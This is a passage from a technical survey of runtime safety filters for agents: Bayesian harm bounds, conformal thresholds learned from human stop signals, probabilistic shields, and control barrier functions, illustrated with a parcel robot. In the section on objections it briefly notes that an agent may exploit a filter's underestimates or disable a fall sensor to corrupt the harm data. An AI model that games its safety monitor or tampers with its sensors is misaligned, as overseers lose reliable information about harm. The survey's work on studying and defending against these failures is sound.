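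Four filters were each tested over 10,000 episodes. One used the largest product, one the credible set and one the posterior average. The fourth, a "cheating" filter included for comparison, used the hidden list itself. At small C, the cheating filter had almost no deaths and the posterior average had none. At larger C, the posterior average led to frequent deaths and generally earned less than the cheating filter. Even the cheating filter had many deaths at C = 0.1, because taking 25 steps with a 10 percent risk each gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

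The credible-set filter's performance depended strongly on α. It rarely rejected an arm when α was near 1, and deaths were frequent, but it rejected almost every arm when α was near 0, so there were few deaths and little reward. Intermediate values performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better on both deaths and reward and sometimes worse on both. The largest-product filter was about as cautious as the credible-set filter with a low α, although its theorem did not apply because the observations were not independent.

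Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95 percent confidence requires α below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. The filter rejects almost everything when α is that small. At α = 0.1, the theorem's lower limit on how often the estimate is high enough is 1 − 0.1 × 1,024, which is far below zero. The theorem therefore gave no guarantee at the settings that let the agent earn a useful reward.

In a separate run of 10,000 episodes without filtering or explosions, a large α made the credible set's estimate at or above the true harm probability much more often than the theorem required. But this high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, and for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. Tests of such a filter should therefore separately measure how often it underestimates the harm of dangerous actions.

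### Objections to the guarantee

The experiment favoured the guarantee because the truth was always among the 1,024 candidates. If the prior excludes the truth, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a filter that considers only two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. They add that, for independent data, the posterior can still concentrate on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the true distribution. This helps a filter only to a limited extent, because a hypothesis can predict the drivers' routes well and still be wrong about what is dangerous.

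Including more hypotheses creates a different problem, because the filter can then block too many actions. If all 2¹⁰⁰ possible maps of the 100-tile floor have the same prior, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³² for 95 percent confidence. The credible set then includes nearly every map that the data have not ruled out, and the filter blocks any tile that nobody has crossed. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, such as a description of one way the crossing could go wrong, instead of a complete model of the world. They leave this as an open problem.

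The theorem also does not limit how cautious the filter can be. It only bounds the true probability of harm from above, so an estimate of 1 for every action would satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. The parcel robot is in this position because the hypothesis that the tiles are loose stays in the credible set. The filter therefore blocks the crossing, and the robot never gets the evidence that would show whether the tiles are loose.

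The proposed remedy is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Suppose a member of staff drives the robot across the patch once, under supervision, and nothing happens. That outcome has probability 0.99 if the stand was the reason, 0.94 if lift traffic was, and 0.10 if the tiles are loose. The posterior probability of loose tiles falls from 0.05 to about 0.005, and every rule in the table then permits the crossing. The drive helps because the hypotheses predict different outcomes for it, whereas they predict the same outcomes for the detours. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves that the safety trigger rarely fires for a different Bayesian agent, which can rely on trusted mentor policies, but nobody has shown the same for the credible-set filter.

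Computing the posterior is another obstacle. The bandit had few enough hypotheses for exact calculation, but most realistic problems have too many. Random samples from the posterior, as in the previous section, work poorly when α is very small, because a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.00005 has a 95 percent chance of not appearing among 1,000 samples. Bengio and colleagues accept that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They propose training a neural network in advance to produce the estimates quickly, and using sampling methods that search for cautious but plausible hypotheses. Bengio adds in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computation alone.

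That reply concerns the long run. At any given time the network will have errors, and a reward-seeking agent may learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. Matt MacDermott, a co-author, agrees in a forum post introducing the paper that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. He describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

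A last objection is that the robot can corrupt the data about harm. Suppose the filter learns of falls from a tilt sensor. While the sensor works, "the robot fell" and "the sensor recorded a fall" predict the same observations, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the robot disables the sensor, later data fit "the sensor recorded a fall" better, and the true hypothesis, "the robot fell", loses probability. Bengio and colleagues reply that, with a small enough α, the credible set very probably contains both hypotheses until the first failure. If the true hypothesis already counts tampering as harm, the filter can then refuse the first attempt. However, the small α again makes the filter overcautious.

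Later proposals keep this approach. The filter in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reacts if the probability of harm crosses a threshold or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The second condition resembles a check against a credible set of meanings for a rule. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state their guarantee relative to the posterior and concede that a bad prior or too little data can make the posterior wrong.

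### Setting the threshold from labelled violations

Conformal prediction does not need an accurate posterior. It takes a score of any quality and uses labelled examples to find a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose people have labelled 199 of the robot's proposed actions as violations, and the filter has computed the posterior average for each. The designer uses the tenth smallest of these scores as the blocking threshold. If the next violation comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 200th among all the scores. The probability that it falls below the threshold and becomes a false permit is therefore at most 10 / 200, or 5 percent.

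The argument holds even if the posterior average isn't a correct probability. If the posterior is overconfident and gives many real violations a low score, the tenth smallest violation score might be 0.03, and the filter blocks the evening crossing, which scores 0.067. If the posterior separates violations well, the tenth smallest might be 0.30, and the filter permits the crossing. A score that separates violations poorly still leads to more false blocks, because more harmless actions score above a low threshold.

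The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The guarantee is weaker in one respect than the credible-set bound, which covers all times and all proposed actions at once. The 5 percent is an average over possible sets of labelled examples and over future violations, so a filter could meet it while missing every violation of one rare kind.

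*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends the rule to episodes of several steps by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of steps. With a limit of 5 percent and 25 steps, the designer needs at least 499 labelled violations. With fewer, the rule sets the threshold so low that the filter blocks everything.

Calibrating a score does not add information to it. *G-CARB* (2026) quantifies this limit for harmful and harmless cases that the filter cannot tell apart. If a fraction p of these cases is harmful and the filter lets them through with probability q, the expected harm is pq. To keep it below a limit a, the filter must block the harmless cases with probability at least 1 − a/p. For example, if 20 percent of the patches that look like the one by the lifts have loose tiles across many buildings, a filter with a limit of 5 percent must block at least 75 percent of the harmless crossings.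 To block fewer within the same limit, the robot needs a new observation, such as a reading from a sensor that detects the tiles moving.

### Learning from people who stop the robot

Recordings of careful drivers contain no violations, so they cannot be used to calibrate a threshold in this way. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) get the missing examples by having a person watch runs of a robot's existing policy, often in simulation, and stop a run when it first looks unsafe. Each stop yields one error state. The person does not have to steer the robot or state the rule.

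One filter warns when the current state lies within a set radius of a recorded error state. To choose this radius, it calculates the distance from each of the N error states to its nearest neighbour among the others. The radius is the k-th smallest of these N distances, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the permitted miss rate. A new error state then falls inside the warning region with probability at least 1 − ε. For ordinary distances without ties, this probability is also at most 1 − ε + 2/(N + 1). With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, k is 21 and the probability then lies between 80 and 88 percent.

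Most uses of conformal prediction set some examples aside for calibration. Feldman and colleagues prove that, with nearest-neighbour distances, the same error states can both define the region and calibrate it. This helps when failures are scarce, because the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of calibration examples. That limit is 4 percent when all 25 examples are used for calibration and 9 percent when only 10 are set aside.

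The guarantee extends to whole runs, so on average at most a fraction ε of the runs that the person would stop will pass without any warning. The bound needs no correction for the number of steps, because each stopped run contributes exactly one error state, its last. A run without any warning has no warning in that last state, which happens with probability at most ε. But a warning in the last state counts as a success even though it may come too late to prevent a crash. Feldman and colleagues suggest having people stop runs early, when a collision seems imminent, or having designers mark a state several steps before the failure.

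A region built only from error states can include much harmless space. Feldman and colleagues therefore also subtract the distance to the nearest state from a safe run, which reduced false alarms in their tests without affecting the guarantee. In their simulation, a quadrotor flying among obstacles unknown to its controller collided in 52 percent of runs. With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, the filter's warnings prevented every collision in 50 test runs but also ended many flights. In 20 repetitions with 500 test runs each, the share of runs that crashed without a warning stayed within the guaranteed limit. A random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, did about as well when it gave safe and unsafe examples equal total weight. The other classifiers did worse.

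The method also worked on simulated camera images. One author watched 200 flights towards a gate and stopped 45 of them. The average miss rate over 20 random splits of these flights stayed below ε.

A filter trained on one observer's stops learns that person's idea of safety. With two observers, Feldman and colleagues propose building a region from each one's stops and checking whether it covers the other's error states at the expected rate. If so, the designer can pool the data. If not, the filter can warn in either region, which keeps the miss rate within ε for each observer but adds false blocks where only one of them objects.

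### When the new runs differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee assumes that future error states come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The total variation distance d measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the distribution of error states shifts by d, the probability of catching a new one may fall by as much as N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²), where N is the number of recorded error states. With N = 25, ε = 0.05 and d = 0.1, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 5 to 23 percent.

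Feldman and colleagues varied where the simulated quadrotor started, which changed how often it hit each group of pillars. When the labelled runs came from only one half of the room, the miss rate rose steeply as more test runs started in the other half. When a quarter of the labelled runs started in that half, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent for every mixture of starts. So the labelled runs need to include each kind of failure, but not necessarily in the same proportions as the test runs. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold as errors occur, but their guarantees are somewhat weaker.

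The filter's own interventions can cause such a shift. In one simulation with ε = 0.1, Feldman and colleagues added the warning region to the controller as an obstacle. The quadrotor still collided in 32 percent of 50 runs, down from 52 percent with the unmodified controller. It no longer failed inside the region, but it had new collisions just outside, near the corners of the obstacles.

They got a better result by leaving the controller unchanged until its planned path entered the region, then switching to a backup controller that steered towards a recorded safe run. Collisions fell to 14 percent. Until the first warning, the robot behaves exactly as it did when the person watched it, so the miss-rate guarantee still applies. There is no guarantee after the switch. If every warned run ended safely, the collision rate would be at most ε times the original rate, about 5 percent here. The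 observed rate was close to this bound over larger sets of runs, but well above it in this test.

Feldman and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor 30 times, on six combinations of start and goal. One author had watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for reasons such as passing too low over a table or through a ladder. Compared with simulations of the original controller, the real flights passed higher over the table and stayed out of the ladder, though they occasionally entered the warning region. Because this comparison used simulations of the original controller, the flights do not measure any reduction in failures on the real quadrotor.

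## Looking several steps ahead with a probabilistic shield

The rules in the previous section score one proposed action. A harmless action can still lead to a state from which harm is hard to avoid, as when the car drives past the last point where it could brake in time. If every outcome were certain, a filter could avoid such states by keeping the system inside the safe set. But people may step out of a lift at any moment, so almost every route through the lobby carries some chance of a collision, and a filter that allowed no risk would keep the robot parked. A probabilistic shield calculates the probability of failure over the next several steps and blocks an action if that probability is too high.

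### The lowest risk within k steps

Let F be the failure set and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. V(k, s) is the lowest probability, over all policies, of entering F within k steps of s. It is 1 for every state in F. For all other states V(0, s) = 0, and the values for longer horizons follow from those for shorter ones:

Q(k, s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(k − 1, s′), summed over all next states s′,

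V(k, s) = min Q(k, s, a), taken over all actions a.

Q(k, s, a) is the risk of taking action a now and the safest available actions for the remaining k − 1 steps.

Suppose the parcel robot reaches the lift doors and can wait, drive slowly or drive fast. Somebody walks out during the next step with probability 0.2. The robot then hits the person one step later with probability 0.1 if it waited, 0.2 if it drove slowly and 0.6 if it drove fast, even with the best evasive action. If nobody walks out, there is no danger. No action causes a collision within one step, so Q is 0 for all three at k = 1. At k = 2, Q is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for waiting, 0.04 for driving slowly and 0.12 for driving fast.

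### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold permits every action whose risk is at most λ. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, preferred a relative rule, which later work still uses as a baseline. Their rule permits action a in state s if δ × Q(s, a) ≤ V(s), where δ lies between 0 and 1. The shield permits only the safest actions at δ = 1 and every action at δ = 0.

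The table applies both rules at the lift doors, with the chance that somebody steps out changing over the day.

| Time | Chance that somebody steps out | Risk of waiting, slow, fast | λ = 0.05 permits | δ = 0.5 permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.01 | 0.001, 0.002, 0.006 | all three | waiting, slow |
| Afternoon | 0.20 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.12 | waiting, slow | waiting, slow |
| Rush hour | 0.80 | 0.08, 0.16, 0.48 | none | waiting, slow |

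At rush hour the absolute threshold blocks all of the robot's actions, which is Jansen and colleagues' objection to it. The relative rule always permits at least one action, but it depends only on the ratio between the risks, so it blocks a risk of 0.6 percent at night and permits one of 16 percent at rush hour. If waiting carried no risk, the relative rule would block every action with even the slightest risk, for every δ above 0.

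Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. They estimated how the ghosts move by counting the ghosts' moves in small mazes. Safety doesn't depend on which dots remain, so they left the dots out of the model, which reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They looked 10 steps ahead, because over an unlimited horizon the probability of failure is often 1 and errors in the estimated model accumulate.

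Over 300 training games with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 percent. The share rose from 4 to 40 percent with two ghosts and only from 1 to 7 percent with three. With four ghosts the player never won, although its average score improved. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep three or four ghosts from encircling the player. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16 to 71 percent.

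### Why a whole run can exceed the limit

Q is calculated as if the safest actions will follow, but the policy may take another risk at the next step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* gives an example of how these risks add up, restated here with a robot that must pass through three doorways. At each of the first two, the robot can drive through with a 10 percent risk of collision or wait until the way is clear, at no risk. At the third, a 10 percent risk is unavoidable. The limit on collision risk for the whole run is 20 percent.

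At the first doorway, driving straight through has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, counting the unavoidable risk at the end. Waiting has a risk of 0.10. An absolute threshold of 0.2 permits driving through, and so does the relative rule with δ = 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.10. The numbers at the second doorway are the same, so both rules permit driving through again. A robot that drives straight through both doorways collides with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

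An ideal shield would keep every policy within the limit and never interfere with a policy that stays within it without help. When the limit is 0, such a shield exists, and it permits exactly the actions that keep V at 0. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no such shield.

The proof uses a robot at a fork. Chance sends it left or right with probability 0.5 each, and on either side it can stop or drive into a forbidden area. The probability of driving into a forbidden area must not exceed 0.5. A policy that drives in on only one side is within this limit, but one that drives in on both sides always breaks the rule. Suppose the robot has gone left and proposes to drive in. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done on the right, and the shield has no record of that. If the shield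 permits driving in on both sides, it fails to enforce the limit. If it blocks driving in on either side, it interferes with the policy that drives in only on that side, which was within the limit.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Two of the paper's shields make opposite assumptions about the branches the robot did not take. The optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour there. Its budget starts at the limit minus the lowest possible risk of the run, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for the doorways. Each action uses up Q − V, the amount by which it raises the risk above the lowest possible, multiplied by the probability of reaching the state where the robot takes it. Driving through the first doorway uses 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09, which leaves 0.01. Driving through the second would use 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.08, so the shield makes the robot wait. The total risk is then 0.19.

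This works because the doorways come one after another. At the fork the risk budget is 0.5, and driving in on the left adds a risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield permits it. In runs that go right, the shield permits driving in there for the same reason, so the overall risk can reach 1. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices made so far are consistent with some safe policy.

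The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere until the robot has acted safely enough. At the doorways, the worst policy has a risk of 0.271, above the limit of 0.2, so the shield makes the robot wait at the first doorway. This lowers the worst-case risk to 0.19, so the shield lets the robot drive straight through the second. At the fork, it blocks the forbidden area on both sides. The shield always keeps the whole run within the limit if some policy can do so, but in the paper's experiments it was no more permissive than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

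A saturated shield is safe for every policy and cannot permit any further policy without losing that property. At the fork, one saturated shield lets the robot drive in only on the left, and another only on the right. Such shields always exist, but the paper gives no way to compute one directly. Instead, its program approaches one by starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions and going through recorded choices one at a time. For each choice, the program calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also permitted that choice, and adds the choice if this risk is within the limit. The order matters because permitting a useless choice early can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a useful choice later.

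The shield can also add permissions during operation, but only between runs. If it could add one mid-run, when the robot requests one, it would permit driving in on the left in runs that go left and on the right in runs that go right, and the overall risk would again be 1.

In a simulated drone delivery where the limit on the probability of failure was 0.2, an agent trained without regard to safety failed with probability 0.24. A version of the rule from Jansen and colleagues that compares the difference between risks instead of their ratio allowed all of the agent's actions. The shield built from recorded choices kept the probability at 0.20 and allowed 66 percent of the actions, compared with 21 percent for the shield that allows only the safest. In a battery-management task, the difference rule allowed an agent to fail with probability 0.48 even when the limit was 0.01. In a few other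 cases, the difference rule was both safe and more permissive. The shields built from recorded choices needed a lot of data, and in most tasks came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 choices.

### Two exits and one unknown rule

All these calculations take the failure set as given. With a learned constraint, each candidate constraint has its own failure set. Computing the lowest risk under each candidate and then averaging the results, weighted by the candidates' posterior probabilities, can make a dangerous action look perfectly safe.

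Suppose the parcel robot can enter a one-way corridor that ends in two exits. One exit is forbidden, and each is equally likely to be the forbidden one. If the left exit is forbidden, the robot can leave by the right at no risk, and vice versa. The lowest risk is 0 under each candidate, so the average is also 0 and the shield lets the robot in. But the robot cannot turn back, and whichever exit it takes breaks the rule with probability 0.5.

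Averaging the lowest risks gives the right answer only if somebody will tell the robot which rule applies before it has to choose. Otherwise the robot needs one policy for the whole mixture. If R(π, C) is the probability that policy π breaks constraint C, then

Σ P(C) min R(π, C) ≤ min Σ P(C) R(π, C),

where the sums run over the candidate constraints and each minimum is over policies. The left side is 0 in the corridor and the right side is 0.5. A shield should use the right side, which means averaging over the candidates first and minimising afterwards. It then assigns a risk of 0.5 to entering the corridor and can send the robot another way while there still is one.

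Taking the worst case instead of the average does not help if the filter still minimizes risk under each candidate before combining the results. The larger of the two minimum risks is also 0, so the credible-set rule from the previous section would let the robot in if it used these minimums as its harm probabilities.

The single policy may still respond to what the robot observes. If a sign inside the corridor shows which exit is forbidden, the policy "read the sign, then take the other exit" has no risk. If the camera can read the sign on only 80 percent of days, the risk of entering is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

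A similar error can arise even when the constraint is certain. To save computation, Jansen and colleagues calculate the danger from each ghost separately and then combine the results. If there is a ghost at each end of a corridor, the player can escape either one by running towards the other, so each separate risk can be 0 even though the player is trapped. This may have contributed to the poor results with three and four ghosts.

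### Counting the same doubt once

Uncertainty about the constraint also affects how risk adds up over time. As the first section showed, crossing the same doubtful patch again does not raise the chance of at least one violation. If the patch is forbidden with probability 0.05, that chance is still 0.05 after 20 crossings. A shield that treats the crossings as independent would instead compute 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. With a limit of 0.10, it would stop the robot long before the twentieth crossing.

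Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low. Suppose exactly one of 20 patches is forbidden, each is equally likely to be the forbidden one, and the robot crosses all of them once. The robot is certain to break the rule, but the same formula gives 0.64. The risk per crossing is 0.05 in both cases, so the shield cannot calculate the total risk from that number alone.

It has to record which candidate constraints the robot has already violated. Let U be the set of these candidates, and let n(s′, U) be the total posterior probability of the candidates outside U that the robot would violate by entering s′. If the robot learns nothing about the constraint on the way, the lowest probability of any new violation within k steps is

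R(k, s, U) = min Σ P(s′ | s, a) [n(s′, U) + R(k − 1, s′, U′)],

where the minimum is over actions, U′ is U together with the candidates newly violated at s′, and R(0, s, U) = 0. The first crossing of the patch adds 0.05 and moves that candidate into U, so the other 19 crossings add nothing. In the corridor, either exit adds 0.5. The recursion therefore handles both examples, since it chooses each action for all the candidates together. If signs or objections can reveal the rule, the posterior also has to become part of the state, and the shield updates it after each observation.

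The drawback is that searching for the best plan can involve up to 2ᴴ different sets U for H candidates. That is 8 sets for three candidates, but far too many to handle for 1,000 sampled maps. Checking a single fixed plan is much easier, because the designer only has to count the sampled maps in which the plan breaks a rule.

This calculation counts only the first violation, so it ignores any later crossings of the patch. If each crossing would do fresh damage, the designer should instead limit the expected number of violations, which is 20 × 0.05 = 1 here. The expected number is a sum over steps, so the shield no longer needs U, though it must still choose one policy for the whole mixture.

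### When the transition probabilities are also uncertain

The recursions so far take P(s′ | s, a) as known, but in practice a designer usually estimates it from samples. Suppose a robot has driven over a stretch of polished stone 100 times without slipping. The observed frequency of slipping is 0, so a shield that uses this as its estimate treats slipping as impossible. But a 95 percent confidence interval for the slip probability runs from 0 to 0.036.

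Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield from such intervals. All the intervals must hold at once, so each needs a much higher confidence level. For a model with 1,000 transitions and 95 percent confidence overall, each interval may fail with probability only 0.05 / 1,000. This raises the upper end for the polished stone to 0.10, and it takes about 290 drives without a slip to bring it back to 0.036. No number of drives can prove that slipping is impossible, so the method has to assume a minimum probability for every transition that can occur, unless the designer already knows which ones can.

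The shield treats the remaining uncertainty as a game. The robot chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses the worst transition probabilities for the robot that the intervals allow. In the recursion, Q becomes the largest value of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(k − 1, s′) over all permitted probabilities. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true environment is one of the adversary's options, so the real risk cannot exceed the calculated one. The shield can be more cautious than necessary because the adversary may choose different probabilities each time the robot visits a state, whereas a real floor is equally slippery every time.

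The shield controls the risk of the whole run with a violation budget, which starts at the limit. With each action, the policy must assign a budget to every state that may follow. Each budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the expected budget under the worst-case transition probabilities may not exceed the current budget. At the fork, a policy with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, which allows it to drive into the forbidden area on only one side.

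This explains how Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can prove that every policy the shield permits is safe and that, if the shield computes the worst-case risks exactly, some permitted policy earns at least as much reward as any safe one. The impossibility result applies to shields that receive only the proposed action, whereas here the policy must also commit, before the fork, to what it will do on each side. An ordinary controller doesn't output budgets, so in their experiments they trained the policy with the shield in place and set the budgets with a heuristic.

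They compared four shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The shield based on point estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently failed to keep the safety rule with the required probability. The two shields based on intervals met the requirement throughout. They earned lower rewards with few samples, but with more samples their rewards came close to those of a shield that used the true probabilities. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, which is enough to show large failures but not to verify a limit of, say, 1 percent.

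The samples came from a simulator that could start in any state, including dangerous ones. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) instead infer hidden properties such as friction while the robot operates, and use conformal prediction to set a safety margin.

A game of this kind is less suitable for an uncertain constraint, because an adversary that can decide whether the patch is forbidden will always decide that it is. The shield then blocks the patch whether the posterior probability that it is forbidden is 0.05 or 0.95.

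### Assembling a shield for a new rule

A designer may accept that degree of caution for the few candidates in a credible set, where the shield must prevent everything that any of them forbids. But the credible set changes with the evidence, and computing a new shield after each change may take too long. Preparing a shield for every combination of rules in advance also quickly becomes impractical, since ten possible rules already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

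Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, prepare one shield per rule and combine them at runtime. When several rules apply, the combined shield first permits only the actions that all of their shields permit. This can leave some states with no permitted action, so the method removes every action that might lead to such a state, and repeats this until each remaining state has a permitted action. The researchers designed the method for robots that discover obstacles as they drive, and did not test it on learned constraints.

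The second step is needed in the corridor with two exits. One shield forbids only the left exit and the other forbids only the right, so each lets the robot enter the corridor, but they have no permitted action in common at the far end. The program marks that state as a dead end and works backwards until it removes the action of entering. The robot therefore stays out of the corridor as long as both rules are in the credible set, even if one has a very low posterior probability.

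The robot may also learn of a rule too late to obey it. If a member of staff objects while the robot is already on the patch, the new shield may not cover the robot's current state. For navigation, Corsi and colleagues avoid this by treating all space outside the sensors' range as unsafe and keeping the old shield until the robot reaches a state that the new one covers. This works for walls, which the sensors detect from a distance, but not for an unwritten rule about floor in plain view, because the old shield treated that floor as safe.

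In their robot-navigation experiments, the shields prevented every violation. Preparing the separate shields took minutes. Combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than computing each new shield from scratch. A few seconds is too long for a filter that must act before the robot's next movement, but it may be acceptable if the rules change only occasionally.

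### Making risky actions less likely

A filter can also reduce the probability of a risky action without ruling it out. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, write the safety rules as a logic program in which each fact may have a probability, such as "there is an obstacle in front, with probability 0.8". A neural network can supply these probabilities from camera images. The program then calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results to sum to 1:

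π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) π(a′ | s), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

In their example, a car accelerates with probability 0.5. There is an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, and if there is one, accelerating causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If all the other actions were certain to be safe, the shield would lower the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.14 / 0.64, or about 0.22. The risk of a crash in that step would fall from 0.36 to about 0.16.

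Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state, according to the program's own probabilities, but they do not set a limit on the remaining risk. At the end of the corridor, where both exits are safe with probability 0.5, the formula leaves the policy unchanged. The shield also evaluates only the next action unless the designer adds future transitions to the program, which requires a model of the environment and makes the calculation much slower.

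Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend the method to longer behaviours called options. An option is a fixed rule for choosing actions that runs until a stopping condition holds, such as "drive north to the next junction". Its safety is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. For an option o that has just moved the agent from s to s′ by action a, this gives the recursion

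S(s, o) = average of P(safe | s, a) × [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) S(s′, o)],

where β(s′) is the probability that the option stops in s′. A neural network learns S from observed transitions, so the method needs no model of the environment, and the shield reweights options in the same way as single actions.

The shield was tested in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On a larger map with a long safe detour, a network trained in advance reduced violations to nearly zero. With a network that learned alongside the policy, the agent still committed 87 percent fewer violations than the same agent without a shield, and 83 percent fewer than one trained with a penalty on violations. The logic rules were correct and the sensors had no noise, so the tests measured how well the shield looks ahead when the rule is known.

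Multiplying the safety probabilities of individual steps is wrong when the rule is uncertain. Ascari and colleagues assume that, once the states and actions are known, safety at one step is independent of safety at the others. An option that crosses the doubtful patch 20 times would get a safety of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, but the correct value is 0.95. A designer could correct this by learning a separate S for each candidate constraint and averaging them, weighted by the posterior. This average is valid, unlike the average of minimum risks in the corridor, because an option behaves the same way under every candidate.

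The correction applies only up to the end of the option. If "drive to the next junction" takes the robot into the one-way corridor and stops just before the exits, it breaks no rule under either candidate and receives a safety of 1. The shield would let the robot in, and each of its next two options would have a safety of 0.5. To catch this, the designer would have to define options that continue through an exit, or add the lowest risk that a single policy can achieve from where the option stops.

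## Correcting continuous controls with a barrier function

The shields in the previous section choose from a short list of actions, but a parcel robot's motors accept any speed up to a maximum. If the controller proposes a speed slightly too high, the filter can lower it instead of refusing the command. Control engineers do this with a control barrier function. Its value measures how far the robot is from the edge of a safe set, and the filter limits how fast that value can fall.

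### The barrier condition

Suppose the robot moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the control. The term f(x) is the motion that occurs whatever the controller does, and g(x) describes how the control affects the state. A function h defines the safe set as all states with h(x) ≥ 0. It is a control barrier function if, in every state of that set, some available control satisfies

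∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The gradient ∇h(x) is the change in h per unit change in each state variable, so the left side is ḣ, the rate at which h changes over time. The function α increases with h and is 0 at h = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where the constant γ is the barrier gain.

The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge, where h is large, but not at all at the edge, where h is 0. With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes ḣ + γh ≥ 0. Multiplying by e^(γt) turns the left side into the derivative of e^(γt)h, so e^(γt)h never decreases. Therefore h(t) ≥ e^(−γt) h(0), and a robot that starts inside the set stays inside.

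Suppose a wall stands 10 metres along a corridor, a robot is at position p, and the control u is its velocity. Then h = 10 − p and ḣ = −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ γ(10 − p). With a gain γ of 1 per second, the speed limit is 2.0 m/s at 8 metres and 1.0 m/s at 9 metres. A robot that starts at 8 metres and always drives at the limit has 0.74 metres left after one second and 0.10 metres after three. A gain of 0.5 halves the limits, so the filter intervenes earlier. A higher gain lets the robot approach faster, but it then has to brake harder near the wall.

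### The smallest correction

Many controls may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the proposal u₀. It solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x).

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. The constraint stays linear for a barrier of any smooth shape, since x is known at runtime and every term except u is therefore a number.

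The solution has a simple form if the motors have no limits. Let a = ∇h(x)g(x) and b = −∇h(x) · f(x) − γh(x), so that the constraint is a · u ≥ b. The permitted controls lie on one side of a straight line, or of a plane if there are three controls. If the proposal lies on the permitted side, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves it at right angles to the line, just far enough to reach it:

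u = u₀ + a (b − a · u₀) / ‖a‖².

For example, suppose the proposed action for the robot at 8 metres is to drive at 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. Here a = (−1, 0) and b = −2, so the formula reduces the speed towards the wall to the limit of 2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The formula no longer applies with motor limits or several barriers, but standard solvers can compute the corrected action quickly enough for a robot.

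### A boundary in an uncertain place

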